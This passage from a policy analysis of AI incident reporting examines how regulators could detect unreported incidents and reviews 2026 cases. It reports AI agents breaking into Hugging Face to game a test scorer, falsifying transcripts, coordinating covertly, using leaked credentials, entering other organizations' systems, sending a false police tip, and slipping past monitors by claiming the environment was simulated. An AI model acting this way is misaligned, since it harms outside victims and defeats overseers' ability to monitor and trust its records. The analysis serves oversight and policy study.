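NHTSA could try this on the Austin school-bus cases, with the incidents that Waymo's monitoring detected as one list and those that the bus cameras recorded as the other. The agency has asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident. NHTSA would also need to know whether the monitoring had flagged the filmed cases before the citations arrived, because a case that Waymo learned about from a citation is not evidence of how well its monitoring works.

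The estimate depends on accurate matching. If investigators miss five of the 40 matches, perhaps because someone wrote down the wrong date, the estimate rises from 100 to about 114. The definition of a reportable crash matters even more. If the company had no duty to report the ten unmatched crashes in the police records, the police list shrinks to 40 and the estimate falls to 80, which would mean the company has reported every crash it had to.

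### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, but severe crashes are more likely to be on both. A crash that sends someone to the hospital brings the police, and the company very likely knows about it too. A scraped bumper may not appear on either list. The matches therefore come mostly from severe crashes, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

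The same 80 reports, 50 police records and 40 matches could come from a much larger number of crashes:

| | Company reports | Police records | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | 40 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| Minor crashes | 40 | 14 | 4 | 140 |
| All crashes in one calculation | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

Separate estimates for the two groups add up to 180 crashes, with 90 on neither list, compared with only ten on neither list in the single calculation. Splitting the crashes by severity therefore helps, but it leaves few matches in some groups. Five matches among the minor crashes instead of four would lower the estimate for that group from 140 to 112.

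Contact between the people who keep the lists causes the same error. If police routinely call the company after a crash, the company's list will include nearly every crash on the police list, even if the company is bad at finding crashes by itself. Telematics can have a similar effect, because the violent crashes that trigger an automatic signal to the manufacturer are also the ones police are likely to attend. For a regulator, the estimated number of missing reports is therefore best read as a minimum. An estimate of 20 may justify an investigation, but reports may still be missing when the estimate is zero.

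### Incidents with no second list

The method needs at least two lists, but for most incidents inside AI laboratories the developer's own records are the only one. With nothing on list B and no matches, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A regulator that receives five reports from a developer therefore can't calculate how many other incidents there were.

A developer could create two lists of its own by having automated monitoring and human reviewers search the same logs, but it would have to keep their findings separate until both searches were finished. This would be worth doing, though the estimate would probably be too low, because a deception subtle enough to get past the software may get past the reviewers too. A regulator would also have to get both lists from the developer.

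## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an incident found by the company that was attacked

Once an AI model gets into someone else's computers, its developer no longer has the only record of what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized the agents were its own a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

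### What each company knew in July

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could hack, but it didn't intend the agents to have internet access. They got it anyway and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The earliest action that Hugging Face later recovered dates from July 9. The agents entered its live systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

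July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the intruder moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. By then the company had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, and both assumed that an attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

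OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report on August 26. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and staff traced it to the hacking test. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

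| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | Agents enter its live systems | Unaware |
| July 13 | Cuts off the agents' access | Unaware |
| July 16 | Announces the intrusion, source unknown | Unaware of its own role |
| July 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its data is affected |
| July 19 | Still doesn't know the source | Gets an alert about its own systems |
| July 20 | Confirms that the credentials match | Makes the connection |
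| July 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* noted that early public accounts disagreed about how quickly OpenAI had detected the attack and recognized its source. It cited a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognized its own agent. OpenAI's August account supports that order of events. It is also consistent with Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which drew on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Willison noted that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for help revoking the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

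OpenAI did find evidence of the attack itself, but partly by luck. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had done nothing more after July 13, the alert would not have gone off. OpenAI might still have connected Hugging Face's announcement with its own test, but it hadn't done so in the three days before the alert.

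### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Around May 26, an internal team noticed that agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging notes on an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same hacking test that later led to the attack. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

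The agents' activity then overloaded an internal server, which went down late on July 4. Investigators found the next day that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the software flaw to the supplier. The company resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

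OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It said that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. General Motors' engineers had likewise failed to put together what they knew about the ignition switch. OpenAI's staff had much less time to put the evidence together, but they had also received two alerts about agents in the weeks before the attack.

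### Why attribution was the weak point

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events showing what the intruder did, but these didn't readily show who the intruder was, because the agents worked through short-lived computing environments and other companies' public services. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' work, but nobody there was searching them for an attack on Hugging Face. The matching credentials connected the two sets of records. This resembles matching crash reports with police files, but one shared credential is much stronger evidence than a similar date and street.

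Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's account doesn't establish when Hugging Face noticed that name or whether its staff could tell whose server it was. Tracing the outside storage account would have led an investigator first to its owner, an unrelated user whose credential had leaked online.

A less capable victim, such as a hospital or a small software firm, might have missed the intrusion altogether. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts, and then AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyze the attack data, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model that it could run on its own computers, which a hospital or a small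 firm would probably not have had ready.

In that case, OpenAI could still have found the stolen credentials on July 20 and warned the victim, because its July 19 alert didn't depend on anything Hugging Face had found. But it would have had to work out from its own transcripts what the agents had done with the credentials, and outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account, if it chose to give one.

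A developer that wanted to hide its role could have chosen not to call Hugging Face. Hugging Face would then have had a server name it might not recognize, and police would have been looking for a human hacker. The police could have demanded records from the services the agents had used, but that would have taken time, and some records might no longer have existed. An employee might also have come forward.

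OpenAI disclosed the incident the day after it made the connection, sooner than any of the ordinary deadlines for AI developers in California, New York or Illinois require. It deserves some credit for that, but by then it knew that Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so staying silent would have been risky.

### What came out later

On July 30, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that agents had also used credentials already exposed online to get into four accounts on four other public services. A service would have trouble noticing this kind of access, because the intruder logs in just as the real customer would. The break-in that Hugging Face saw was easier to recognize.

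OpenAI's August report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. They used the application to relay their activity. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI found that one user's account had been misused at the service where agents had stored their files, but found no evidence of other harm there.

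The same report describes two earlier occasions when OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. On May 13, an agent in a training run used an exposed access token, a string that works like a password, to look for a missing file. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion.

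These events make the July incident look less isolated, even if they were unrelated to it. OpenAI's agents were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face's site almost two months earlier. OpenAI published this account of May 13 after 105 days.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited two outside organizations, the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. The three reviewers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt is also the outside researcher in OpenAI's later dispute with three of its safety staff.

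The agreed review period ran from June 26 to July 13, and the reviewers concentrated on the last week. It excluded the events in May and the days from Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 to OpenAI's on July 21, when OpenAI discovered its role. The reviewers didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

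The review was valuable evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI knew and when. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that this remained an open question. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face can confirm parts of OpenAI's account from its own records, such as the contacts on July 17 and 20, but not who at OpenAI saw the June 27 alert.

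OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the reviewers' report except a general description of their terms. The reviewers wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring, though readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment of what was important.

Parts of the evidence were also unreliable. OpenAI gave the reviewers more than a thousand transcripts, and the reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those they evaluated. The agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification the reviewers saw was small in scale, and the agents' recorded reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. An altered transcript would still mislead an investigator who read it.

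The reviewers had so much data that they used AI agents to help analyze it, and the agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A regulator with a small staff would face the same difficulty.

### How California read its threshold

On August 10, a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

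Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has claimed that the Hugging Face attack caused any. That leaves the category for a model that deceives its own developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions and found each of them uncertain:

- **Deception.** The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts in July didn't show whether they had tried to conceal it.
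- **The test exception.** OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether agents would attack a real company, so the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably didn't apply.
- **Catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The reviewers' findings about falsified transcripts, which appeared 16 days after Snow testified, considerably strengthen the case on deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which isn't the same as subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. But the agents were tampering with OpenAI's record of what they had done, and a monitor might rely on that record.

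It is still unclear whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company could reasonably count as evidence of increased risk, but the attack fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Snow's reading is defensible, but others are possible. In discussing the law's design, Arnold and Llerena rightly note that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until they have the information a report would provide.

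An earlier version of SB 53 had broader terms. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Without that requirement, the loss-of-control category might well have covered the Hugging Face attack. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after OpenAI and several members of Congress opposed it. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. The state attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack, despite the absence of a reporting duty.

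Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If an incident as public as this one falls below the reporting threshold, a lack of reports to the Office of Emergency Services doesn't show whether developers are obeying the law.

### Whether the EU required a report

OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organization GovAI. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to do so. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

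The main argument against a duty is that the act may not cover the model involved. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never intended to release drove most of the attack. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased AI models, explains that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition of a provider also depends on putting a model on the market.

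That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved. OpenAI had released it by late August, and the model's agents had read protected data at Hugging Face and used the shared message board. If the model was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI would have had trouble claiming that no model covered by the act had taken part.

Lawyers can also dispute whether the harm was serious enough. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Counting from July 20, a report would have been due on July 25. Counting from July 5, when staff discovered the takeover of OpenAI's internal server, it would have been due on July 10, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. But a breach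 of OpenAI's own test systems probably would not have counted.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. It says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer that is unsure whether it must report therefore has some reason to do so anyway, as OpenAI did here. But a developer that reports one incident may not report the next. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

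### The AI Office asks for more

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It had said it preferred to start with informal technical discussions, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It then sent its first formal requests for information, dated August 24. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under the article that requires incident reports, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

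Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests on August 29. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission didn't publish a full list. Sending similar questions to many companies lets the office compare their answers and may reveal incidents at developers that had disclosed nothing.

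In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation specifically of OpenAI and Anthropic, over the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. It isn't clear whether the Euronews report refers to the August requests or a second round.

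The Commission hasn't said publicly what was missing. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". OpenAI had excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the outside reviewers' scope, so the reviewers could not answer many of the questions a regulator would have about its security and monitoring. OpenAI's technical report covers these subjects at length, but the company chose what to include.

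A developer that ignores a formal request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw it from the market.

The companies may argue that the AI Office can't ask about models they never released. Lawyers were contesting the act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, so the office can question them about those, but the research model may be a harder case. In early December the office still appeared to be gathering information and had announced no finding or fine.

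### Near misses, attribution and preserved data

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations for changing the reporting laws are to cover near misses and to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. The events at OpenAI before the attack give some idea of what these changes could achieve.

If a law had required OpenAI to report near misses within 72 hours of discovering them, the company would have had to report the takeover of its internal server, which staff found on July 5, by July 8. Agents reached the internet again that day and entered Hugging Face's live systems three days later. A regulator would probably not have acted quickly enough to prevent the attack. But when Hugging Face announced on July 16 that unknown AI agents had broken in, an official who had read OpenAI's report would have known to call OpenAI, which might have revealed the connection several days sooner.

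If every failed attempt to get around a restriction counted as a near miss, developers could file thousands of reports that nobody would read. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone, and METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for a similar reason. A workable rule would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system or reaching the internet when its developer had forbidden it. Wei and Heim found that people hadn't agreed on a definition of an AI "incident" by July 2025, so the wording would take some work.

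Companies might also look less hard for problems if they had to report each one they found. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a developer can't avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. They would also let companies send many reports periodically, in anonymized and aggregated form. That would reduce the burden, but anonymized, aggregated data sent months later wouldn't have helped anyone identify OpenAI's agents on July 16.

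GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. One method would be to attach an identifier to everything an agent sends over the internet. This would work best for agents that stay on the routes their developer intended. OpenAI's agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, where an identifier could easily have been lost. An agent that knew about the identifier might also try to remove it, and a criminal running a downloaded model wouldn't use one.

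Searching records may be more dependable. A victim could give a regulator the stolen credentials and server names from its investigation, and the regulator could require each major developer to search its logs for them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the same comparison by chance on July 20. The search would need safeguards because a list of working credentials is dangerous. It would also depend on developers answering honestly, although one that denied a match would risk a much more serious charge if someone later proved the match.

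A search is useless if the developer has deleted the logs, so GovAI proposes specifying what data developers must keep. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5. According to Willison's timeline, the company also deleted the agents' messages at about that time. Both can be true if the preserved copy includes the messages, but a clear rule would have specified in advance what OpenAI had to save. The reviewers had to reconstruct some of the times in their analysis and warned of small errors.

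Keeping every log would be expensive and somewhat risky. Logs from a hacking test contain stolen credentials and working attack methods, which would be valuable to a thief. Developers could reduce the costs and the risk by keeping full transcripts for a few months and basic network records for longer. Because agents falsified some of their transcripts, the network records should come from systems that the agents can't alter.

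Developers may resist all this if candid reports expose them to penalties. GovAI therefore proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. These could bring in reports that a regulator would otherwise never see, but they could also protect a developer that ignored repeated warnings and then promptly reported the resulting incident. It would be sensible to protect the act of reporting and still hold the company responsible for its earlier negligence, though its lawyers might then advise it to say as little as possible. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, in which the developer wouldn't choose the dates.

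## Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: incidents found in old records or disclosed late

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched old records of their own tests for similar events, and both companies found incidents that nobody had reported. Google learned of three more from a testing contractor and said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. Where the discovery date is known, the public learned of the incidents between six days and about seven weeks later.

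| Incident | Date | Company found out | Victims told | Public told | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Date not given | September 18 | About four months |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | 97 days |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27 (one not reached) | July 30 | Up to four months |
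| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | At least seven months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18 | Date not given | About two months after the tip | October 9 | 83 days |

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and gave that announcement as the reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff wanted to know whether its model Claude had also reached the internet during tests that should have been cut off from it. On July 23 they found transcripts in which this might have happened and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day they had identified break-ins at three organizations. The review covered 141,006 test runs.

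All three break-ins happened in tests from Irregular, a firm that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the victims. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

Among other things, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The registry's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced the package to Anthropic as a result.

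In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, as Anthropic reported on September 9. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

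Both rounds of searching found the same four break-ins, which is fairly reassuring. If each round is treated as a list, the formula for overlapping lists gives a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, with none missing. But the rounds weren't independent, because Anthropic used AI agents in both and knew what the first four break-ins looked like by the second. Both rounds could have missed a break-in that Claude doesn't recognize as one.

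### Why old records show what live checks missed

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that these tests were connected to the internet, so nobody was watching for an attack on a real company. The people who read the transcripts in late July knew what to look for and had more time. A live monitor has to judge an action quickly, often before its consequences are clear, while staff searching old records can take days and repeat the search with better tools.

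Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring or a closer reading of the logs could have exposed the problem sooner. It later tested new monitors on the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI case because Claude repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. A search of old records can fail in the same way if the reviewer trusts the model's own account.

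Finding old incidents also depends on having kept the records. Anthropic could find the January break-in in August only because it still had the transcript, which would have been gone if the company deleted transcripts after six months. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity only as far back as November 2025.

Finding rare incidents takes a thorough search, because random spot checks are likely to miss them. The first three break-ins involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A regulator's inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. A targeted search of all the runs is expensive. OpenAI has described its review as covering "billions" of runs, and it put the cost at more than $500,000 a day, according to a headline cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason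 Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Few companies will spend that much without a reason. Anthropic had the January transcript in its files for about six months before OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search them. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review it began because of Hugging Face.

### Google and *The Wall Street Journal*

Irregular's warning to Google about the Gemini incident most likely resulted from Anthropic's search, although neither Irregular nor Google has confirmed this. Anthropic told Irregular about the faulty setup on July 27 and wrote that neither company had known of it before. Irregular's spokesperson said that the Gemini incident involved the issue that had affected other AI companies, and that Irregular notified all the relevant companies in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout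 by Google’s AI* (2026).

In May, Google's model Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular, but Google published nothing. On September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, Google confirmed the incidents to *The Wall Street Journal*. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only because the newspaper had asked for comment.

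Google felt the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google also said the incidents caused no damage and that Gemini stopped each time it realized the target was real. Those are fair reasons to consider the incidents less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's models had also stopped when it realized its target was real, and Anthropic published that case within a week of finding it.

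It is a little unclear whether Google told the victims itself. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said, "We ensured the three entities were made aware", which could mean that Irregular told them. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Adkins's team contacted them directly. Neither report gives a date, and the parts of her statement they quote don't mention any government agency.

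By September, Google was one of the few big developers that hadn't disclosed an incident of this kind. Anyone who knew that several of Irregular's customers had been affected could have asked its other customers whether they had been too. Honda's low injury figures were a similar clue.

A company may answer a reporter quickly because it knows the story may run anyway, but it doesn't have to say more than the reporter has already learned. Google confirmed the three incidents but named neither the victims nor the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't easily check its claim that there was no damage. Cruise had ignored *Forbes* when the magazine asked about the dragging.

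A regulator with authority over testing firms could have learned more by requesting information from Irregular. Irregular knew which developers to warn in late July, so a single request could have revealed incidents at four of them.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18 (early morning on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions, but it had trouble finding the figures.

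OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 29 days later. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Sam Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but Marles says Altman didn't mention the incident.

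The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and didn't see the email until the following afternoon. Its staff confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, says the agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

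Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations the next day, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). His speech came 97 days after the agent's access. It took 55 days for OpenAI's security team to document the incident and another 29 for OpenAI to send the email, and the government had the matter for the remaining 13. Detection took the longest, but the 29-day delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the incident.

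OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. That reason has some merit, since a vague warning can waste a security team's time. But a short message in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start fixing the weakness. The agency couldn't do that until it knew about the problem, and somebody else might have used the weakness in the meantime.

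OpenAI's account also wasn't final after the extra month. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Its public post 18 days later listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The two statements might refer to different kinds of credentials. If they don't, the agency relied on a false reassurance for those 18 days. OpenAI has consistently said that the agent accessed no individual patient records, but neither it nor the government has released the logs, and no independent party has confirmed this.

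Three other agencies were involved. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on September 10, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24. OpenAI said its agents' activity at the institute hadn't met its disclosure thresholds, because the data they retrieved appeared to be public. The agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many other failed attempts it has decided not to disclose.

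In this case, some outsiders had their own evidence. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had linked groups of agents to OpenAI and found that they had probed the institute's site and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review.

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. His government set up a taskforce, which is examining, among other things, whether the access broke the law. It also told agencies to take stock of their older computer systems and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI. OpenAI had faced no sanction by September 24. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was unclear whether the incident counted as a hack.

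OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to the parliamentary committee on October 6. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support a law requiring companies to report breaches.

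Much of this timeline is public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. A minister released almost 100 pages on November 23. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At the same hearing in Sydney, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites. He said it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving an American police force, which complained that it had waited two months to be told.

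Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used its tip form to write that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

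Philadelphia's police department said that the tip had gone to spam and nobody had investigated it, but still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip that gets past a spam filter can send detectives after an innocent person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports the two-month delay, which would put Anthropic's notice in the second half of September.

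The complaint doesn't necessarily contradict Orr. He was describing how quickly Anthropic would report a breach after finding it, while the police were counting from the day of the tip. Anthropic might have found the tip in September and called the police the same week. But unless people outside the company know when it found the tip, they can't tell whether it met the standard Orr set in Sydney.

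The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In others, Claude ran commands on somebody else's server or got data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal effects. It didn't name the organizations, partly because they had asked it not to, but the police identified their own department.

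On September 9, after searching 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported no further cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip was almost eight weeks old by then. The September report can still be accurate, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the break-ins. But a reader in September could easily have concluded that the search had found nothing more to report.

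### Whether any law required a report

Probably none of these incidents was reportable in the United States, where SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force.

- **Google.** Nobody has alleged death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no public account describes Gemini deceiving Google, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't apply. The EU's position is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know which version of Gemini was involved or whether it was on sale in Europe.
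- **OpenAI.** SB 53 didn't apply to the Medicare incident for the same reason, at least on the published facts. OpenAI used an internal model, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its government now plans to introduce one in 2027.
- **Anthropic.** The company says that Claude never tried to hide what it did in the four break-ins, which would rule out California's deception clause. In the October cases, Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. That comes closer to subverting a developer's controls, but it would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Office is questioning Anthropic about the first three break-ins. No reporting law appears to cover the false tip.

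If the Medicare incident had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have expired on August 15, and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the later date. But reports under these deadlines go to a state office, not to the victim, so Services Australia might not have heard any sooner even if OpenAI had filed on time. Anthropic, by contrast, contacted its first three victims within three days of finding the break-ins.

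### How much voluntary disclosure reveals

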